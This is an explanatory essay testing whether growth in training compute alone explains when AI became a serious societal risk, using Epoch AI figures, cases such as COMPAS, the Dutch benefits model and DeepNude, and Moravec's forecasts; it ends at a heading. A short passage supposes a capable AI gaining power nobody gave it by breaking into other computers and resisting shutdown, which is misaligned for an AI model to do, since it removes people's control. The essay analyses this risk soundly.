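# Does growth in computing power alone explain when AI became a serious risk to society?

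## The claim and the four premises it rests on

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built with machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Between 2012 and 2025, developers increased the number of calculations behind their largest systems about a billionfold. Over the same period, legislators, companies and many researchers came to treat AI as a serious risk to society, meaning a real prospect of grave harm to many people or to institutions.

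A common account holds that earlier AI was harmless only because computers were too weak, and that the danger began once they were strong enough. The growth in computing power is hard to dispute. A machine that could finish the calculations behind AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, in one day would need about 1,800 years for those behind GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. It is harder to say whether computing power alone explains the timing of the risk. The answer depends on what goes into an AI system, how one dates the start of a risk, and what "explains" means.

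### What training is, and what goes into it

A model is a fixed pattern of arithmetic containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves all of them slightly. It repeats this across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The average error is called the loss.

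Developers train the most capable models, called frontier models, in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then develops particular skills and behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes post-training as reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He says models learn at this stage to do things such as solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that the pre-training loss does not depend on post-training.

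In 2020, Ben Buchanan wrote *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper sums up the three ingredients of machine learning in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute counts only the operations in the final training run, not those in earlier experiments, while inference compute counts the operations a finished model needs each time someone uses it. Algorithms are the design of the model and the methods of training it. Data are the examples the model learns from, and their quality matters as well as their number.

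Better algorithms or data can substitute for compute, at least up to a point, so researchers measure all three on one scale. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. If an improvement lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since some base year. To show how much algorithms and data can matter, the essay cites gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge.

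If "compute" means effective compute, it already includes improvements in algorithms and data, so the common claim that compute explains everything is true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if "compute" means the number of operations performed.

### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

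The 6 has a plain origin. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ for the same model.

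The rule needs some care with many recent models, which send each token through only a small part of the network, because only the parameters in that part count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for any one token. Each trillion training tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-3's entire run, and using the full parameter count would give a figure 33 times too high. The rule leaves a bigger gap for post-training. In reinforcement learning the model also has to generate its own attempts at a task, which requires further operations, and companies publish so little about this stage that, according to Epoch AI's essay, there is no reliable way to work out a growth trend for it.

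### How fast training compute has grown

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010. The last column is arithmetic.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee (the game of Go) | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
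| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 740 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |

Estimates of the yearly growth in training compute agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put it at 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. With models up to September 2025 included, Epoch AI gives 4.4 in its headline and 4.7 (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2) in the underlying regression. The newest figure, from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, covers only the largest language models. It puts growth in their training compute at five times a year since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months and a rise of about 10,000 times in all.

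Most of this growth came from companies deciding to spend more, and those decisions have causes of their own, so "computers were too weak" is a misleading description of it. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI splits a yearly growth factor of about 4.2 into more chips (1.7), longer training runs (1.5) and faster chips (1.4). These multiply to somewhat less than 4.2 because some models lack data on one or more of them. Over seven years, faster chips alone would give about a 10-fold increase, compared with more than 20,000-fold for all three together at the full yearly rate.

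There is almost nothing to add to the table for the leading models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been about seven times higher by then. Even the Grok 4 figure is uncertain, because it relies largely on public statements by its maker, xAI, and Epoch AI calls those statements often vague. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, but its *Our latest work* gives no training compute for either. For Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model of 2026, an analysis titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation of around 10²⁷ FLOP, which he based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute.

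Then, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders' estimates had been too high and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Developers keep such numbers secret, so outsiders have little against which to check Anthropic's statement about its own models. If it is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less training compute than Grok 3 did in early 2025.

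That would not contradict the fivefold trend, because the trend follows the largest training runs. *Data on AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the top ten in training compute at its release. For years the largest models were mostly also the most capable, but by 2026 that is no longer a safe assumption.

### The account as an argument

Set out in steps, the common account looks like this:

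1. Earlier systems posed no serious societal risk.
2. Their lack of ability kept them harmless, and lack of compute limited their ability.
3. With more compute, the methods and data then at hand would have produced dangerous systems.
4. So the growth of compute fixes the date at which serious risk began.

Experts who stress compute tend to make a weaker claim. Epoch AI writes that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale", but it counts data as part of scale. Buchanan went on to work in the Biden White House. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he counted the "centrality of computing power" among the hypotheses that had come true. One can hold either view and still think that AI would have become a serious risk at a quite different time without new methods.

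A single well-documented case of grave harm from an early system is enough to refute premise 1. Premise 2 combines two claims. The first, that early systems were harmless because they were weak, leaves out people's decisions about where to use a system. A crude program with authority over welfare payments can ruin lives. The second claim is that early systems were weak because they lacked compute, but the reason could also be that nobody had yet found a good enough method or assembled enough data. The table gives a little evidence that method mattered. The transformer, the design on which the GPT models build, first appeared in 2017 with a training run about 250 times smaller than that of AlphaGo Lee the year before. This shows that a decisive change of method could be demonstrated with far less compute than was available at the time. It doesn't show that compute was unimportant, since the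 design later proved its worth in much bigger models.

The claim depends mostly on premise 3. That premise concerns something that did not happen, so nobody can look it up, but researchers can test parts of it by running old methods on new machines. Premise 4 is strictly a conclusion, and the other three premises are not enough to establish it. Even if old methods would have become dangerous with enough compute, they might have needed far more than the actual dangerous systems used. In that case, AI would have become a serious risk later than it did, and compute alone would not explain the date.

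### When did serious risk begin?

There are at least three ways to date it, and they give different years.

Judged by harm done, AI became a serious risk in the 2010s at the latest. From 2013, for example, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checks, in a system under which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Sorting benefit claims takes far less computing power than the largest training run Epoch AI lists for 2013, which used 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

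Judged by measured dangerous ability, AI became a serious risk in 2025. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released their first model under such safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. This is the latest possible date. The ability could have emerged earlier without being reported, because companies only began to write down thresholds in 2023, and nobody can report that a model has crossed a threshold before someone has defined it and built a test for it.

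Legal definitions of risk give other dates. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was the first model to pass this threshold, in March 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. By the same estimates, Grok 3 was the first to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law SB 53, in 2025. Neither date is evidence for the common account, because legislators defined the risk by an amount of compute. Growth in compute would therefore have determined both dates even if the models were harmless.

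Ability can also come before harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* summarises two polls of American adults, from June and September 2026, which found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. A poll of individuals would probably miss attacks on companies or governments, so the result is weak evidence that no harm occurred. It is still a reason not to assume that harm began when the ability appeared. The choice of date matters a great deal for the argument because Grok 3 used more than a hundred million times as much compute as the largest run of 2013, so two people who date the risk differently are trying to explain quite different amounts of compute.

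### Necessary, largest, sufficient

"Compute explains it" can mean that growth in compute was necessary, so that without it serious risk would not have begun when it did. On this reading, better algorithms and more data could also have been necessary.

The claim can also mean that compute made the largest contribution. Because the inputs multiply, their shares of progress only make sense on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew 1,000-fold and better software was worth a factor of 10, compute supplied three quarters of the progress, because 1,000 is three factors of ten and the software gain is one. The date when AI became a serious risk would still depend on the software gain. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute in use. In those cases the two contributions can't be cleanly separated, so any split is partly a matter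 of convention.

In its strongest sense, the claim is that growth in compute was sufficient, and "alone explains when" requires this sense. The claim then implies that serious risk would have begun at the same date if only compute had grown, while algorithms and data stayed as they were in some base year.

A little arithmetic shows what hangs on this. Let *G* be the joint compute-equivalent gain of all the improvements in algorithms and data since the base year, and let compute grow by a factor *g* each year. The old methods would need *G* times as much compute to reach the same ability, so the delay is

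delay in years = log *G* ÷ log *g*

With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gain from software equals 1.4 years of compute growth, a 100-fold gain equals 2.9 years, and a 1,000-fold gain equals 4.3 years. This rather favours the common account, since even very large improvements in software move the date by only a few years.

But the formula assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the same abilities. If they had levelled off below that point or run short of data, no amount of compute would have made up the difference, and the delay would never end. The formula also assumes that compute would have grown just as fast. Most of that growth came from spending, and investors would probably not have kept paying for ever larger training runs of methods that had stopped improving. If compute had grown only through faster chips, at 1.4 times a year, matching a 1,000-fold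 gain would have taken about twenty years.

The claim's plausibility also depends on the base year. Someone who starts from 2020 already has the transformer and pre-training on web text, and needs to argue only that a far larger GPT-3 would have been dangerous. But the "earlier AI systems" in the common account go back much further, and in 2012 there was no transformer to scale up.

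## Whether earlier systems were harmless

A case refutes the first premise, that earlier AI systems posed no serious risk to society, only if the system used little compute and the harm came at least partly from the system itself, not just from the people and rules around it. The second condition is much harder to check, and most of the disagreement about the cases below is about that condition.

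Training AlexNet in 2012 took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which two consumer graphics cards performed in less than a week. A small company or a determined amateur could therefore have trained any system that needed less compute.

### Scores that officials acted on

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It dates from 1998, and by the time Dartmouth published *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* in 2018, courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders. The software converts defendants' answers to a questionnaire into scores from 1 to 10.

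Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), has kept the workings of the reoffending score secret but has disclosed the form of a related score, which predicts misconduct while a defendant awaits trial. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) lists eight items, including pending charges, missed court dates and employment status. The program multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about sixteen operations per defendant. Northpointe chose the items from 38 candidates and fitted the weights to the records of 2,831 people in one Michigan county. One fitting step on a table of that size takes roughly 2,831 × 38² ≈ 4 million operations. Even a million such steps would take about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than training AlexNet took.

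COMPAS, the reoffending score, probably needed little computing power. Dressel and Farid (2018) showed in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* that a simple linear formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and volunteers with no training in criminal justice averaged 62%.

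Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the volunteers did clearly worse than the software. Where only 11% of defendants were rearrested for violent crime, COMPAS reached 89% accuracy, while people who got no feedback on their guesses reached 60%. A program that always predicted "no rearrest" would also have reached about 89%. Dressel and Farid's result therefore does not show that such tools are useless. It does suggest that computing power was not what limited their accuracy, because an ordinary regression kept up with the commercial tools in all of Lin and colleagues' tests. Elaborate machine-learning models have not done better than simple ones at this task either.

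The best-known charge against COMPAS comes from ProPublica journalists Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016). In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found a data error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the rates of wrong ratings.

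Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness. Both sides had a point. The score's overall accuracy was similar for white (59%) and Black (63%) defendants. But if police rearrest one group more often than another, a score that is equally reliable for both will generally produce more false alarms in the first group unless its predictions are nearly perfect.

Wrong scores do harm only if somebody acts on them. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After adoption, judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores and much more likely to confine people with high ones. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Other changes in the courts may explain part of this, but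 the comparison is still fairly good evidence that a weighted sum changed who went to jail. It is less clear whether the change was harmful on balance, since judges confined fewer people.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more serious damage. The tax authority's self-learning model scored each application for the risk that it contained errors. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, nationality entered the score through two inputs: whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the age of the applicant's citizen number. In July 2020 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality discriminatory. It also found it unnecessary, because less intrusive methods were available. The benefits office shut the model down the same month, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2024),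 the upper house. In December 2021 the office received a fine, partly for the model.

The government has not published a compute figure, but a generous upper limit is 5.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 8,000 times less than training AlexNet took. This assumes a hundred facts about each of the roughly 583,000 households that received the benefit, or 58 million numbers in total, and a million operations on each number.

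The model's share of the damage is uncertain. The scandal had tens of thousands of victims, as Melissa Heikkila reported for Politico, and one mother she interviewed lost nine years to a mistaken tax bill. But officials decided the selected claims by hand, and the rules of the time let them reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error. Even Amnesty International, which campaigned against the model, describes it in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) as a small but important part of the scandal. Regulators have established that the model discriminated in selecting people for scrutiny, but nobody has established how many of the ruined families came under suspicion because of it.

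### Speed and reach

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

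High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and prices fell further. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

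The selling program needed about one multiplication a minute and no training. It isn't machine learning by the definition used so far, which limits what the case can show about AI. Hardware did matter to the high-speed firms, though they needed it for quick reactions more than for large amounts of arithmetic.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which counts against the idea that they set it off. American prosecutors put part of the blame on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. The feedback between automated programs is better documented than the trigger. The crash was closer to a near miss than to a disaster, because exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd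 trades and the market recovered.

Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar is the most serious case here and the hardest to attribute to an algorithm. Starting in August 2017, the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in a campaign of killing, rape and arson. Soldiers and nationalists had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to them, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission described the company's response as slow and ineffective, but it did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent examination of that question.

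Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company accepted BSR's conclusion that it had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence.

Neither investigation measured what the ranking system added. Such a system determines which posts each user sees first, largely by predicting what the user will react to. An early version that Facebook described in 2010 did little more than multiply three numbers for each interaction with a post: how close the user was to the person involved, what kind of interaction it was, and how recent it was. By 2017, machine-learning models had replaced that version, and Facebook did not publish how much compute it used to train them.

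People can also spread hatred by following pages and forwarding messages, without ranking algorithms. Amnesty International argued in 2022, partly from leaked company documents, that Facebook's algorithms had amplified anti-Rohingya posts. The allegation is plausible, but no outsider could directly measure how large the effect was.

The case is also weaker evidence against the compute account than COMPAS or the Dutch model. Each ranking is a small calculation, but Facebook had about two billion users by 2017, and serving them took enormous data centres. However, better AI might have reduced the harm in Myanmar. According to Reuters, Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015, and its automatic tools worked poorly in the language.

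### Small models that generate images and molecules

In 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an application that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He withdrew it within days, but copies survived. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) identifies the original application as a variant of pix2pix, a small model that turns one kind of image into another. In pix2pix, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

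Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2017) introduced pix2pix in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. They trained one version on 400 pictures in under two hours with a single graphics card, which is at most 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at the card's top speed. DeepNude's creator told the press that he had used more than 10,000 pictures. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pictures, his training would have taken around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four times AlexNet's total. This is a rough estimate, since his settings may have differed.

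A lack of computing power does not explain why DeepNude did not appear earlier. The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet in 2012 could have done the necessary computation in about a month. But researchers did not publish the method DeepNude relied on, training two networks against each other, until 2014.

The software's causal role is also unusually clear, because it makes the abusive image itself, with no official or market acting in between. It is harder to say how much harm followed. Puri writes that clones of the application still contribute to sexual extortion, but notes that reports of such attacks rarely disclose which model the attackers used.

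The last case concerns drug discovery. In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how AI drug-discovery software could be misused. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company then set their software, MegaSyn, to look for toxic molecules instead of the promising medicines it normally searches for. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software rated as more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The researchers tested none of them, and in 2022 they and their colleagues published a commentary as a warning.

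A computer running at ten trillion operations a second, faster than any Mac of that year, would perform 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in six hours, less than half the computation used to train AlexNet. This figure excludes the earlier training of the model to design molecules.

The experiment established a hazard but did not demonstrate any harm. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, the experiment showed how easily such a system can be redirected, but not that any particular molecule it produced is toxic.

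### Where the power came from

| System | Compute compared with AlexNet's training | What gave it power over people |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (pretrial score) | at most about 1/100,000 | courts' authority over release |
| Dutch risk model | at most about 1/8,000 | officials' power to stop and reclaim benefits |
| Flash Crash selling program | almost none | direct access to a market |
| Facebook's ranking | not published | the attention of most internet users in a country |
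| DeepNude | about 4 times as much | easy copying, and victims' photographs online |
| MegaSyn (six-hour run) | less than half | a dangerous field of use |

All of these systems used far less computing power than the largest training runs of their time, except possibly Facebook's ranking system, about which too little is public to tell. Of the others, DeepNude took the most computing power to train, about a thousandth of what AlphaGo Lee, which only played Go, had used three years earlier. How much harm a system could do depended mainly on where people used it, which had little to do with the size of its training run.

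These cases were chosen because something went wrong or could have, so they do not show that low-compute systems were usually harmful. But one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that such systems posed no serious risk, and the Dutch case is the strongest. A defender of that claim could object that a scoring formula is not really AI. This objection has some force against the Flash Crash program and perhaps against COMPAS, but hardly any against a model that the Dutch state itself ran as self-learning. Restricting "AI" to large neural networks would make "earlier AI was harmless" true largely by excluding the AI that institutions were using.

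### Are these the wrong kind of harm?

A better reply is that the common account is about the dangers that people who worry about advanced AI mostly have in mind: weapons that could kill thousands, or systems that escape human control. On that reading, premise 1 means only that earlier AI posed no risk of this kind, so fake pictures and unfair scores in a benefits office don't count against it.

The narrower premise, about loss of control, holds up well. None of these systems could make plans or resist being switched off. The Flash Crash came closest to a loss of control because the trading programs interacted faster than people could follow, but a five-second trading pause was enough to stop the price spiral.

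The Urbina case matters for mass-casualty risk, the subject of the narrower premise, because it involved a low-compute system. Experts disagree about how much it proves. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, answered that generating so many dangerous candidates rapidly could still speed up weapons-making. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) dismissed the whole scare as unreasonable, remarking that the world already has more than enough chemical warfare agents.

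Von Csefalvay's point is strong, because a list of new molecules adds little to the danger if a would-be attacker can already choose among known poisons but lacks the skill to make any of them. The people who ran MegaSyn were also professionals in drug discovery, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their 2025 safeguards in case a model might help a novice. The Urbina case therefore shows that one step towards a weapon, the search for candidates, needed very little compute once someone had built the right specialised model, but not that a 2015 Mac could create a real prospect of mass death.

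The narrower premise, that earlier AI could not cause a catastrophe, therefore holds, though by a smaller margin than its defenders might expect. But it is a much weaker claim than "earlier AI was harmless", and a theory based on it would address when catastrophic risk began, not when AI became a serious risk to society.

### Russell's two protections

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a different explanation for why earlier systems were safe. He argues that machines pursue the objectives people put into them, and that people are bad at stating what they really want. For a long time this did little damage because AI systems had limited ability, and because researchers mostly used them on toy problems in laboratories, where they had limited scope to affect the world. Russell cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1964 that only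 technical limitations protected people from their own badly chosen purposes.

More compute can weaken the first protection, but the second depends on what courts, governments, companies and users allow a system to do. Unlike the common account, Russell's therefore predicts that a weak system can do serious harm once it has enough scope, as happened in the Netherlands.

Russell's main example is the software that selects content on social media. He points out that it isn't very intelligent, yet it influences billions of people. He also suggests that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to change users' tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. This is a hypothesis, and the investigations of Myanmar did not test it.

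A system's ability partly determines how widely it is used, as a defender of the compute account might argue. ChatGPT would not have found its audience if it had written nonsense. But institutions often want a tool because it is cheap or makes their decisions look consistent, and they don't always check whether it is good. Courts had begun using the COMPAS reoffending score by 2000, and in 2018 Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy with two numbers from a defendant's file.

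The two protections can also fail together. The systems in this section had only the power that people gave them, and people could take it back, as the benefits office did in July 2020. A much more able system might gain power that nobody had given it, for example by breaking into other computers. In that case, the limited ability of earlier systems would have protected people in two ways, by limiting the harm those systems could do with the power they had and by keeping them from gaining more. The timing of the risk would then depend heavily on whatever had raised that ability.

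## Why compute is thought to set the pace, and how forecasts built on it fared

Many researchers think faster computers have improved AI systems more than anything else has. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon, began arguing for this view in the 1970s. If he was right, early systems were weak because they lacked compute, and at least that part of the common account's second premise holds.

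### The case for compute

When Moravec worked on computer vision as a young researcher, his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow for even the basic steps. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that a human brain had about a million times the processing power of that machine. He compared AI research to early attempts at flight. Building an aircraft is close to hopeless without a powerful enough engine, but almost anything will fly with one, and engineers can improve the wings afterwards.

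Moravec also thought researchers were wasting their effort on clever shortcuts because their machines could not run the straightforward solutions. On faster machines they could try out rival ideas and keep those that worked, so a method might be missing because researchers lacked compute. This strengthens the second premise. It does little to support the third, that existing methods would have become dangerous with more compute, because Moravec expected fast machines to help people find new methods.

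Moravec later gave his historical evidence in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He pointed out that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines running AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second. Funding had shrunk, and more research groups had to share it. From 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, and projects that had been stuck for decades began to work. Programs could read print and transcribe speech, and robots drove long distances.

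Researchers had thirty years to find better methods on slow computers, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the hardware held them back. But methods and training data also changed in the same years. By Moravec's own account, the better text-reading programs of the 1990s learned from examples, while earlier ones relied on hand-written rules. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

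Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the theory was missing. He is almost certainly the "JMC" whose initials appear on the file *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also proposed a test. If Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate human-like vision on a single image, because a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one given more time. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 needed about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one picture fully, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

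That is a good objection, and Moravec had only a partial answer by 1998, when he cited programs that took about an hour to find objects in a cluttered bin. But McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for decades on neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, later listed four things that had held them back. Computers were far too slow, there were too few labelled examples, and researchers had chosen poor starting values for the parameters and the wrong kind of non-linear function. The last two were faults of method. By 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had a method that worked, and they wrote in their AlexNet paper that their results could improve if they simply waited for both faster graphics chips and bigger datasets.

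In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end "by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped only for a while, and programs that relied on search or learning overtook the earlier ones as computation became cheaper.

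Sutton's rule describes which methods win as compute grows. It doesn't imply that only compute matters, because some methods keep improving with more of it while others level off, and someone has to find the ones that keep improving. He writes that the winning methods in speech recognition also learned from huge training sets. If Sutton is right, many older AI methods would have gained little from today's machines, which counts against the third premise.

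### Moravec's dates

If ability follows compute, one might hope to forecast human-level AI from the price of hardware. Moravec did this by way of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

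10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that programmers could write software as efficient as the retina's wiring. Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices to estimate when such a machine would be affordable. He had been making such forecasts since 1974, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains how they had changed.

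| Forecast made | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer | late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | by about 2030 |

The estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain rose a hundredfold, but the early dates slipped mainly because nobody paid for the machines. Moravec had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By 1998 he thought no one would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of real people were available more cheaply. AI companies have since spent far more than that on single training runs. Forecasts based on hardware therefore also depended on how much people would spend, which Moravec found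 harder to predict than progress in chips.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

### The machine of 2008

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful estimate of the brain's computation. He put it at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with an uncertainty of several factors of ten, and stated that a computer that fast would also need the right software. The first supercomputer to reach that speed began work in 2008. According to Moravec, several supercomputers had already passed his lower figure of 10¹³ by the early 2000s. No AI comparable to a human appeared when either speed was reached.

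The best of three explanations is that the comparison uses the wrong quantity. A brain's speed corresponds to the compute needed to run a finished system, and leaves out the compute needed to train it first. Another explanation is that the estimate is too low, since the brain may do a hundred times more computation than Carlsmith's central figure. The third is that these machines had other work to do. Moravec noted that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics.

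Running GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the 2008 machine at full speed could in principle have produced nearly 3,000 tokens a second. But training GPT-3 would have kept the same machine busy for ten years, and training GPT-4 would have taken more than 650 years.

The absence of human-level AI in 2008 therefore refutes the idea that a computer as fast as a brain is enough, but not the idea that compute determines the date, because training compute was still very scarce. In 1998, Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory would do the training and smaller machines would run the result, but he left the computing power needed for training out of his estimate.

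### Cotra's forecast

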